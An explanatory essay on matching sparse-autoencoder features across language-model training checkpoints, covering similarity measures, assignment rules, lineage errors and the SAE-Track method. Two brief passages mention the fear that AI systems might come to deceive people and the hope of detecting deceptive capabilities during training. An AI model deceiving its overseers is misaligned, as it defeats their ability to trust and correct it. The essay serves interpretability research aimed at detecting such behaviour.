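# Tracing learned features across training checkpoints, and how far the comparison with cell lineages holds

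## What is a learned feature, and why follow one through training?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions that depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a prediction of the next token. At each step of training, the network makes predictions for a batch of text, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have made those predictions better. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Loading it restores the network as it was at that step, so a training run with a hundred checkpoints provides a hundred versions of the network from successive points in training.

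As the network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Pythia-410M, a small language model often used in this literature, produces 1,024 of them per layer for every token. The list can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space of 1,024 dimensions. These vectors must hold the network's information about the text, such as that the passage is in French or that the subject of the sentence is plural. A property that the network represents in this way is a feature. Most work on tracing features assumes that each one has its own direction in the space, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis, as in Shi, Li and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

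### Why not read single neurons?

The simplest approach, inspecting one neuron (one coordinate of the vector) at a time, works poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is present, projecting the vector onto that feature's direction gives its full strength, while projecting onto the other two gives negative values, which a later operation can set to zero.

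If all three features are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the vector is the same as if none were there. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, with each absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues also point out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Two features can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, and then both neurons respond to both features. In either case, a feature is better identified by its direction than by individual neurons.

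### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers have to estimate these directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few parts at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied SAEs to two Pythia models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled them to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries.

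The procedure starts with running a large amount of text through the language model and collecting the activation vectors $x$ from one layer. An encoder then gives each vector a score on every entry of the dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a matrix with one row per entry, the $b$ terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $z$ is the sparse code. Each of its entries is a latent, and most latents are zero for any given token. A decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

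$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector which that latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latent activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so it penalizes the autoencoder for every latent it uses.

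A small example in the plane has three decoder directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three, the offsets are zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The activation vector (2, 0.4) has scores 2, −0.65 and −1.35. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (2, 0). The squared error is 0.16 because the reconstruction misses the 0.4, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.36. If the active latent were 1.95 instead, the reconstruction would be slightly worse, but the loss would fall to 0.3575. The penalty therefore lowers every activation below the value that gives the best reconstruction. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. This makes the penalty unnecessary, so the loss is just the reconstruction error, which is 0.16 in this example with $k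 = 1$.

Three terms help describe the quality of a dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 1 in the example. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average in the example is (0, 0), guessing it would give an error of 4.16, so the autoencoder explains 1 − 0.16/4.16, or about 96 per cent, of the variance. A dead latent is one that has stopped firing. Gao and colleagues conventionally count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead without countermeasures, and that 7 per cent were dead in their largest dictionary with countermeasures.

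A latent's firing pattern is the set of tokens on which it is active, with its strength on each. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined fired almost only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Other latents covered contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". Removing the first latent's contribution from the activations worsened the model's prediction of the letter "s" most, as one would expect after an apostrophe.

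A latent is only an estimate of a feature. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary was missing a good deal of what the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A readable latent is decent evidence that the activations carry some pattern, but much weaker evidence that the network uses that pattern as a unit.

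### Why look at more than the finished network?

An SAE needs only activations, so a researcher can train one at any checkpoint, for example to date the appearance of a concept. Most dating so far relies on the network's outputs, which can mislead. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 of its training, and the model ranked "is" above "are". When they passed the same internal vector through the finished model's output matrix, "are" ranked higher. Early in training, then, a test of behaviour may record when the output matrix became able to use information that the layers below already held.

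Another reason to follow features through training is to explain a capability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia models of several sizes, trained from many random starting points, begin to give better than random answers at around step 1,000. Something inside them presumably changed shortly before, and a record of which features appeared when would at least suggest candidates for that change.

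The remaining reason is safety. Cunningham and colleagues motivate their work partly by the fear that AI systems might come to deceive people. A developer who saw a feature connected with deception growing stronger halfway through training could investigate before the run ended. For now this is a hope, and it requires that the dictionary contain such a feature and that the developer recognise the same feature at the next checkpoint.

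### Which training runs are open to inspection?

Outside researchers can only trace features through training runs whose checkpoints someone has published, and there are few of those. The standard set is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), from the research group EleutherAI. It contains 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on their data in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Comparable suites at the time had far fewer, with 8 per model for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. Van der Wal and colleagues later added nine more runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, for a total of about 7,000 new checkpoints. They also list an older set of ten GPT-2 runs in two small sizes, with 600 checkpoints per run.

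The other main supplier is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), whose OLMo models are larger and more recent. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as Pythia. Ai2 has also separately released early-training checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes 37 of them, one for every thousand steps from 0 to 36,000. The newest suite is Olmicro, which Ai2 announced in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. It has five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints according to oaoage's Japanese news item *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). Olmicro has four recurrent layers for every attention layer, so findings from Pythia may not carry over to it unchanged.

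The timing of a suite's checkpoints matters more than their total number. He and colleagues found that the output matrix of the Pythia models reorganises between roughly step 512 and step 1,600. Pythia has two public checkpoints in that stretch, at steps 512 and 1,000. Olmo 3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000, TinyLlama starts at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. Researchers can use those models to study slow changes late in training, but they will miss the period when much of the structure seems to form. None of the suites includes a frontier commercial model.

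### The correspondence problem

Suppose a researcher trains one dictionary on activations from step 10,000 and another on activations from step 100,000, each with 32,768 numbered latents. In the small example above, swapping the first and third latents leaves the loss at 0.36, so the loss doesn't favor any particular position for a feature. Cunningham and colleagues call the order of their own dictionary arbitrary. Its latent number 4 responded to legal terms and court cases, but number 4 in another dictionary might respond to semicolons. The numbering therefore doesn't show which latent at step 10,000, if any, corresponds to which at step 100,000.

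The lists differ in more than their order, so a search could not fully line them up. He and colleagues call such matching error-prone, citing work by Paulo and Belrose, because dictionaries that start from different random seeds learn partly different features. Some latents would therefore lack a partner even if the network had not changed between the two checkpoints, and over 90,000 steps of training it will have changed.

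Biologists ask a similar question about which cells of an embryo gave rise to which cells of the adult. They answer it by lineage tracing, which means watching cells divide or giving one cell a mark that its descendants inherit. Features carry no such mark, so any family tree of features depends on the researcher's rule for when two latents at different checkpoints count as the same feature.

Three such rules are in use. The first pairs latents that are active on the same tokens when the researcher runs the same text through both checkpoints. The second pairs latents whose decoder directions point the same way. The third pairs latents that have the same index. This works only if a latent keeps its index across checkpoints, so researchers either start training each dictionary from the previous one or use a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, for all checkpoints.

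The rules can disagree. Suppose that, in the example with three directions in the plane, the network's activations all rotate by 120 degrees between the two checkpoints, and its later layers adjust so that its behaviour stays the same. The feature that used to point along (1, 0) now points along (−0.5, 0.87), where its neighbour used to point. Matching by firing patterns pairs every feature with itself, while matching by direction also finds a perfect partner for every latent, but always a different feature.

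*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed latents by index through the training of Pythia and GPT-2 models and found milder versions of this problem in real networks. The latents' directions kept drifting after the latents had settled on a recognisable meaning. Some latents kept the same index while the tokens that activated them changed. If we identify features by index, such a latent is one feature that acquired a new meaning, but if we identify them by firing pattern, one feature disappeared and another replaced it at the same index.

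## How are features from separately trained dictionaries matched?

In the simplest design, researchers train a new sparse autoencoder from scratch at every checkpoint, then pair the latents by firing pattern or decoder direction. To match the latents, they take a fixed sample of text, compute a similarity for every pair of latents, decide which latents to pair, drop the pairs that are too dissimilar, and join the remaining pairs across successive checkpoints into lineages. Their choices at each step affect how many births and deaths they report.

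### The text sample

Suppose a researcher runs the same 20,000 tokens through the network at steps 10,000 and 100,000, and passes the activations from each step through that step's dictionary. Each latent then has 20,000 activation values, one per token, in the same order at both checkpoints.

The sample size limits which latents researchers can compare. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 32 active per token, the average latent fires on about one token in a thousand, or about 20 times in a sample of 20,000 tokens. Similarities based on so few firings are noisy, and many latents fire even less often. Researchers therefore usually set an alive threshold, a minimum firing rate for a latent to be compared. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, apply the Hungarian algorithm (explained below) to correlations between activations, and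 count a latent as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5 per cent of 20,000 tokens, or 100 times. This makes the similarities more reliable, but in a dictionary like the one above it restricts the history to latents that fire at least five times as often as the average.

The choice of text also affects matching. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on several selections of text, with and without Wikipedia, for two embedding models (models that turn a passage into a single vector). The share of latents with a match ranged from 22.0 to 48.9 per cent for the Gemini model and from 29.3 to 60.7 per cent for Nemotron, depending on the text used to train the two dictionaries and the text used to compare them, although each model itself did not change. A study of training therefore needs to hold both kinds of text fixed across checkpoints, or it will count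 a change of text as a change in the network.

### Three measures of similarity

Let $u$ be a latent from the earlier dictionary and $v$ one from the later dictionary. Write $d_u$ for the decoder direction of $u$, $a_u(s)$ for its activation on token $s$, $\bar a_u$ for its average activation over the sample, and $T_u$ for the set of tokens on which it fires. The three common measures are the cosine between decoder directions, the Pearson correlation between activations, and the Jaccard overlap between the sets of firing tokens:

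$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{d_u\cdot d_v}{\lVert d_u\rVert\,\lVert d_v\rVert}$$

$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s \left(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\right)\left(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \left(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_s \left(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\right)^2}}$$

$$J(u,v)=\frac{|T_u\cap T_v|}{|T_u\cup T_v|}$$

All three equal 1 for a perfect match. The cosine takes the least compute, since it needs only the two decoder matrices and no text. In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, and the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction reaches about 0.13. A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance between random directions. Researchers mostly prefer to compare decoders rather than encoders. An encoder row has to detect its feature without responding to other features that overlap with it,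 so it can change when they do. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which compares small and large dictionaries, follows a proposal by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to identify latents by their decoder directions.

The cosine doesn't depend on when a latent fires, so if a feature's direction drifts, as Xu and colleagues observed, a researcher can record a death and a birth even though the feature's meaning never changed. The risk is greatest early in training. Stecher and colleagues report that at step 1,000, firing patterns were already close to their final form, but decoder directions had hardly begun to approach theirs.

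Decoder cosine can also overstate how well features match. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that, for an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on Pythia-160M, the matched decoder cosine between consecutive checkpoints stayed between 0.984 and 1.000 throughout. According to the paper, the score is this high even for dictionaries whose latents activate on unrelated inputs, partly because decoder directions move so little between consecutive checkpoints. The score therefore can't distinguish a feature that persisted from one that changed its meaning, so the paper matches features by their activations instead.

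Correlation and Jaccard overlap both compare firing patterns, but they can give very different scores. For example, in a sample of ten tokens, latent $u$ might have activations 8, 1 and 1 on the first three tokens and zero elsewhere. Latent $v$ has activation 8 on the first token and 1 on the fourth and fifth. Latent $w$ fires on the same three tokens as $u$, but with activations 1, 1 and 8. The correlation between $u$ and $v$ is 0.96 because the large activation on the first token dominates the sum, but their Jaccard overlap is only 0.2 because they share just one of the five tokens on which either fires. The correlation between $u$ and $w$ is 0.125, while their Jaccard overlap is 1. People who think a latent's strongest activations show what it means will trust the correlation here, while those who care about the full range of contexts in which it fires will trust the overlap.

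Correlation doesn't change if all of a latent's activations double, so a feature that grows stronger over training still matches itself. This helps with matching, but the score doesn't measure the growth. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), a study of an image network, uses Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank in the sample. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the activations then leaves the score unchanged, and a single extreme value has less influence.

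Jaccard overlap does not measure how strongly latents fire, and it depends on the researcher's cut-off for firing. It also gives low scores to pairs of latents that differ in breadth. If one latent fires on 1,000 tokens and another on 100 of those tokens, their overlap is 0.1, although the second fires only where the first does.

Neither measure of firing patterns accounts for a latent's effect on the rest of the network. Two latents can fire on the same tokens and push the output in different directions. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), a study of dictionaries trained on compressed activations, tested how much this matters by ablation, which means removing a latent's contribution and recording how the network's output changes. Matching by correlation and matching by the effect of ablation gave the same result for 79 to 86 per cent of latents, so a firing pattern is a fairly good proxy for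 function. The network itself did not change in that comparison. Between checkpoints, the layers that read the latent also change, so I expect agreement to be lower, though this needs to be tested.

### Choosing the pairs

Comparing two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each gives about a billion similarities, from which the researcher has to choose pairs. The result depends heavily on the rule for choosing them, as a small example shows. Latents A, B and C come from the earlier checkpoint, latents 1, 2 and 3 come from the later one, and a pair counts only if its similarity is at least 0.5.

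| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each earlier latent with its most similar later latent. A and B both match 1, which looks like a merge. C's closest match is 3, but their similarity is below the threshold. Searching back from the later checkpoint matches both 1 and 2 to A, which looks like a split. The same nine similarities can therefore suggest a merge or a split, depending on the direction of the search.

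Mutual nearest-neighbour matching pairs two latents only if each is the other's best match. A and 1 qualify. B's best match is 1, but 1's best match is A, so B is unmatched. C and 3 also qualify, although their similarity is only 0.45.

Greedy matching sorts all the pairs by similarity, accepts the highest, removes both of its latents, and repeats. It accepts A–1 at 0.80, which makes A–2 and B–1 unavailable. The best remaining pair is C–3, at 0.45, so the process stops with one match.

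Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It starts from provisional pairs and checks whether moving a latent to another partner would allow a higher total. Moving A from 1 to 2 lowers the total by 0.05, but it lets B move from 2 to 1, which adds 0.48. The total rises from 1.55 to 1.98, the highest of the six possible pairings. The threshold then removes C–3 and leaves A–2 and B–1.

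| Rule | Accepted pairs | Deaths | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, from earlier to later | A–1, B–1 | 1 (C) | 2 (2 and 3) |
| Nearest neighbour, from later to earlier | A–1, A–2 | 2 (B and C) | 1 (3) |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | A–1 | 2 (B and C) | 2 (2 and 3) |
| Greedy | A–1 | 2 (B and C) | 2 (2 and 3) |
| Hungarian | A–2, B–1 | 1 (C) | 1 (3) |

The similarities alone can't determine which matching is correct. If B disappeared and A became 1, Hungarian matching assigns B a successor it never had and pairs A with the wrong latent. If A became 2 and B became 1, greedy matching reports a death and a birth that didn't happen. Hungarian matching rejects the most similar pair in the table to maximize total similarity, which is sensible if most features persist and less so if many vanish.

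On real dictionaries the choice of rule seems to matter less than this example suggests. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most latents had the same cosine under Hungarian matching as with their nearest neighbour, and the share of matched latents hardly changed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) replaced nearest-neighbour matching with Hungarian matching and got almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978. It uses nearest-neighbour matching as its main method because this takes much less computation. The running time of the standard Hungarian algorithm grows with roughly the cube of the dictionary size, so 32,768 latents need about 35 trillion basic operations. Both comparisons used dictionaries for the same network, where a latent tends to have either one close counterpart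 or none. Contested cases like A and B may be more common between checkpoints, especially early in training.

One-to-one matching also cannot represent a split. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass* connects latents across the layers of GPT-2 by Jaccard overlap. In one example, an early-layer latent for the word "evidence" is replaced in later layers by latents for the same word in mutually exclusive contexts. Suppose a latent split this way between checkpoints, with its firings divided equally among three successors. Each successor would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 with the original and, if the latents fire rarely and with equal strength, a correlation of about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the Jaccard measure gives one death and three births. With correlation and Hungarian matching, one successor continues the lineage, chosen more or less arbitrarily, and the other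 two count as births.

### The threshold

A cut-off is easiest to defend if the similarities fall into two separate groups. Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries for Pythia-160M and found one cluster of close counterparts and another of poor matches, so they set the cut-off at a cosine of 0.7. In one pair with a cosine of 0.75, both latents responded to percentage signs. In a pair at 0.44, one responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and the other to punctuation marks. They match latents once by decoder directions and once by encoder rows, and count a pair only if it appears in both matchings and both cosines exceed 0.7. Under this rule, only 42 per cent of latents matched.

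Other studies use different criteria. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also requires a decoder cosine of 0.7, but it lets several latents match the same one. Stecher and colleagues require a correlation of 0.5. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) requires a cosine of 0.9, and finds that the match rate between two dictionaries for the same network rises as the dictionaries are trained longer, reaching 19.8 per cent after about 200 million activations. Match rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Within one study, a researcher who trains the dictionary longer at one checkpoint than at another could easily mistake the resulting difference in match rate for a change in the network.

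Applying a similarity threshold after matching can also discard acceptable pairs. Suppose A has similarities 0.55 and 0.45 with latents 1 and 2, while B has 0.45 and 0.10. Hungarian matching chooses A–2 and B–1, with a total of 0.90, over A–1 and B–2, with a total of 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 then rejects both chosen pairs, and the acceptable match A–1 is lost. A researcher can avoid this by applying the threshold first and matching only the pairs that pass. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* takes a similar approach, counting the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7.

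### Joining the pairs into lineages

The researcher can join matches between consecutive checkpoints into lineages. If latent 17 at step 1,000 matches latent 402 at step 10,000, and latent 402 matches latent 9 at step 40,000, the three form a lineage. An unmatched latent at the later checkpoint of a pair starts a new lineage, and an unmatched latent at the earlier checkpoint ends one.

Matching errors accumulate across checkpoints. If the procedure finds 90 per cent of the true matches at each transition, and errors at different transitions are independent, then $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, of the features that really persist have an unbroken lineage after five transitions. After 31 transitions, only $0.9^{31}$, or about 4 per cent, do. To keep 90 per cent of lineages intact over 31 transitions, the procedure would have to find 99.7 per cent of true matches at each one. Every miss also adds a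 false death and a false birth to the record. At the 90 per cent rate, the lineage of a feature that never changed would break about three times on average over 31 transitions, so the feature would appear as about four short-lived ones. Adding checkpoints gives a finer timeline, but it also breaks more lineages unless the closer spacing makes each match sufficiently easier.

The errors probably aren't independent, which changes how many lineages survive. Suppose the procedure always matches half of the persistent features correctly and matches the other half correctly 80 per cent of the time. The average at the first transition is still 90 per cent, but now 66 per cent of lineages survive five transitions and 50 per cent survive 31. Almost all the survivors after 31 transitions come from the half that is always matched correctly. In the comparison by Paulo and Belrose, the latents that fired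 most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other dictionaries, and those that fired least often tended to have none, though some poorly matched latents fired a lot. A long lineage may therefore partly reflect how often a latent fires, and a researcher who claims that long-lived features are special has to rule this out.

Wrong matches cause the opposite problem by joining different features into one lineage. If 2 per cent of accepted links join unrelated latents, about 47 per cent of lineages with 31 links contain at least one wrong link. Two features joined this way can look like one durable feature that changed its meaning.

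A chain of matches can also link dissimilar directions even when each match is sound. If a decoder direction turns by 10 degrees in the same plane at each transition, consecutive directions always have a cosine of 0.98, which passes any threshold in use. After nine transitions the direction is perpendicular to where it began. The first and last directions are still matched as one feature, although comparing them directly gives a cosine of zero.

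Comparing the ends of a chain directly is an easy way to check for both problems. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* avoids chains by taking the latents from one checkpoint and layer and finding the best match at every other checkpoint and layer, so an error at one checkpoint doesn't affect the next comparison. But the results depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is the final checkpoint, this method misses any feature that appeared and vanished halfway through training.

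### An early attempt on Pythia-70M

*Sparse Features Through Time*, by Rogan Inglis, was one of the first projects to match features across training checkpoints, and it won the interpretability prize in a 2024 BlueDot course on AI alignment. Inglis trained sparse autoencoders on checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and concluded that features could be matched between them. He also found that simpler features appeared early and more complex ones later, which supports the distributional simplicity bias hypothesis that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones.

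The project took four weeks, and Inglis presents it as groundwork for studies of larger models, with the eventual aim of detecting deceptive capabilities as they form. The finding that matching works needs a baseline, since even two dictionaries for the same checkpoint can fail to match on more than half of their latents under a strict rule. The method could also partly explain the ordering from simple to complex. If simple latents, such as those for a single common word, fire often and are easier to match, they will be traced further back, while broken chains will make rarer and more complex features seem to appear later than they did. The ordering may well be real, but chaining errors could exaggerate it.

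### Counting kinds of features instead of matching them

Some questions about training can be answered without matching individual latents. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) asked when a model trained on English and Japanese begins to represent the same concept in both languages. They took six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model from LLM-jp, a Japanese open-model project, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. For each checkpoint, they trained a separate autoencoder with 32,768 latents on the output of layer 12, using Wikipedia text that was half English and half Japanese.

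They then classified each latent by language, using up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. They labelled it English or Japanese if at least 90 per cent of those texts were in that language, and mixed otherwise. They also sorted the first 100 latents at each checkpoint by hand, according to whether each latent responded to a single token, several expressions of one meaning, related meanings, or nothing recognisable.

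At the start, most latents were mixed between English and Japanese. The share of English and Japanese latents then rose, and late in training the mixed share went up again. The mixed latents had different content in the two periods. At step 100, one fired on fragments of an English aristocrat's title, on "pollution" and on a Japanese phrase about a noblewoman. At the final step, one fired on passages that define a term, in either language. The hand-sorted latents responded to single tokens in the middle of training and to concepts at the end.

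Since the mixed share alone can't distinguish noise from translation, the published version of the study added a second measure. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, score each latent by comparing the variety of tokens that activate it with the variety of their meanings. Both are entropies, which are zero when a single item accounts for every firing and grow as the firings spread over more items. The score is

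$$R_{\mathrm{mono}} = 1 - \frac{H_{\mathrm{semantic}}}{H_{\mathrm{token}}}$$

In their example, a latent fires on "dog" 50 per cent of the time, on "cat" 40 per cent and on "hat" 10 per cent. The token entropy is 0.41 (base 10). Grouping "dog" and "cat" as one meaning reduces the entropy to 0.14, so the score is about 0.66. A high score means that the latent fires on different tokens with mostly similar meanings.

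This measure separates the stages clearly. In layer 14 of a model with 3.7 billion parameters, latents were mixed and had low scores up to about 400 million tokens of training. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, the share of mixed latents fell and scores rose, with latents for groups such as "give", "gave" and "given". After 4 billion tokens, the share of mixed latents rose again while scores stayed high, and one latent fired on "assign", "assigned" and the Japanese word for "assign". The bilingual pattern was strongest in the middle layers and in larger models. Inaba and colleagues also inserted components of the finished model's activations into a half-trained one and found that the bilingual components improved its performance. This is better evidence that the network uses those components than the labels alone.

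These results do not depend on a similarity measure, an assignment rule or a chain, so the errors described above cannot affect them, but they do depend on the dictionaries. The number of latents is the same at every checkpoint, so the percentages are shares of a dictionary's latents, and Inaba and colleagues note that an overly large dictionary may split one concept into several latents.

This approach loses the histories of individual latents. Suppose the model at 4 billion tokens has an English latent for "ritual" and a Japanese latent for the same idea, and the finished model has one latent that responds to both words. The English latent may have widened to include the Japanese word, the two may have merged, or both may have disappeared and a new bilingual feature formed. Any of these changes can produce the same rise in the mixed share.

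## What happens when each dictionary starts from the previous one?

Training one dictionary on the finished network and applying it to every checkpoint would avoid the need for matching. He et al. tried this on Pythia-160M, using the network's output matrix rather than its activations. The dictionary reconstructed the final matrix well but failed on early ones. They also trained 32 separate dictionaries, one per checkpoint. Each fitted its own checkpoint but needed far more active latents, and the latents had no common numbering across dictionaries.

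SAE-Track, the method of Xu and colleagues, is a compromise between these two designs. Each dictionary starts from the weights of the previous one (a warm start) and then trains briefly on activations from the new checkpoint. Latent 500 at one checkpoint therefore begins as a copy of latent 500 at the previous checkpoint, and Xu and colleagues follow it by that number through the whole run.

### Cost and mechanism

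The main SAE-Track experiment uses Pythia-410M and the activations entering layer 4. The dictionary for the untrained network starts from random weights and trains on 300 million tokens. The next four dictionaries train on 5 million tokens each, and all later ones on 15 million. There is a dictionary for each of the first 33 checkpoints and then for every fifth one, 57 in all. The whole series takes about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion for training 57 dictionaries from scratch at 300 million tokens each. SAE-Track also needs only the newest checkpoint and the last dictionary, so a developer could run it while the language model is still training, whereas a crosscoder needs all its checkpoints at once.

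The loss doesn't tie a latent's number to its meaning, so the number keeps its meaning only if the new solution lies close to the old one. Suppose the three directions in the plane from before are now at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with one active latent per token, and training rotates all the activations by 10 degrees between checkpoints. Tokens that activated latent 1 now lie at 10 degrees, still closest to latent 1. A little more training of the dictionary turns latent 1 to 10 degrees, and it keeps its tokens. After twelve such rotations, latent 1 points at 120 degrees and still fires on the tokens it started with.

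Now suppose the researcher has only the first and last of these checkpoints. The activations have turned by 120 degrees in one jump, so each feature lies on a neighbour's old direction. The old dictionary already fits, so further training doesn't change it. Latent 1 still points at 0 degrees, but it fires on the tokens that used to activate latent 3. Only the spacing of the checkpoints differs between the two cases. In this example the switch happens once the jump exceeds 60 degrees. A large dictionary often contains related latents with much closer directions, so a smaller jump could be enough to cause a switch.

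### The continuity argument

Xu and colleagues justify the warm start with a theorem about a single training step. Let $x_t$ be the activation vector for some token after step $t$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights below the layer is never longer than a constant $G$. It also assumes that moving those weights by a distance $\delta$ moves the activation by at most $L\delta$, for some constant $L$ (the Lipschitz condition). One step of gradient descent moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

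$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert \le \eta L G$$

A small enough learning rate therefore keeps the change in activations below any limit one chooses.

Published checkpoints are many steps apart, though, and after $n$ steps the bound grows to $n\eta LG$. Suppose one step can move an activation vector of length 20 by at most 0.01. Over 1,000 steps the vector can move by up to 10, which allows a rotation of 30 degrees. Over 5,000 steps it can move by up to 50, and the bound no longer rules out any direction. Real activations probably move much less because successive updates partly cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so continuity has to be measured. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update.

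Xu and colleagues present the theorem as motivation and admit that real training may depart from it. Their schedule for Pythia uses checkpoints 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 to step 23,000, then 5,000 steps apart, because they expect features to change more slowly later. I therefore worry least about the late gaps.

The risk of a latent switching to a different feature is highest between step 512 and the next several thousand steps, when the network changes fast and Pythia has few checkpoints. The GPT-2 runs that Xu and colleagues also study have a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 2,000, and every 100 steps from there to step 20,000. Running SAE-Track on all of those checkpoints, and again on every tenth, would show how much the latents' histories depend on checkpoint spacing.

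### Three phases and three patterns

To interpret a latent, Xu and colleagues read the texts that activate it most at each checkpoint. They call a feature token-level if it fires mainly on one token, such as "century", and concept-level if it fires on tokens related to one concept, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for user authentication.

They divide training into three phases. During initialisation and warmup, the dictionary contains token-level features and noise. In the emergent phase, concept-level features appear while the noise recedes, and in the convergent phase both kinds of feature settle. Token-level features are present at step 0, before the network has learned anything, because even random weights turn the same token in similar contexts into similar vectors. A dictionary for an untrained network therefore mostly describes the text.

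Individual latents follow three patterns, which Xu and colleagues call maintaining, grouping and shifting. These are their examples:

| Pattern | Latent | Step 0 | Steps 5,000 to 11,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining | 61632 | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| Grouping, to a token | 58153 | unrelated text | laboratory text | "BMRP" |
| Grouping, to a concept | 36072 | unrelated text | "compelling", with unrelated text | "compelling", "credible" |
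| Shifting, to a token | 40671 | "ignorance" | "isFunction", French "graisse" | "Function" |
| Shifting, to a concept | 30867 | words starting with "Catal" | "Catalan", "Louisianans" | Spanish first names |

Xu and colleagues sorted 256 randomly chosen latents into these patterns. A sample of that size gives each share a margin of error of up to 6 percentage points, and the labels rest on human judgement, which they list as a limitation. Each pattern ends in a token-level or concept-level feature, so a latent that began with a clear meaning and ended as noise would fit none of them. Xu and colleagues also exclude latents that never or barely fire. The shares therefore describe how surviving latents got their final meanings, but don't measure how many features the network lost.

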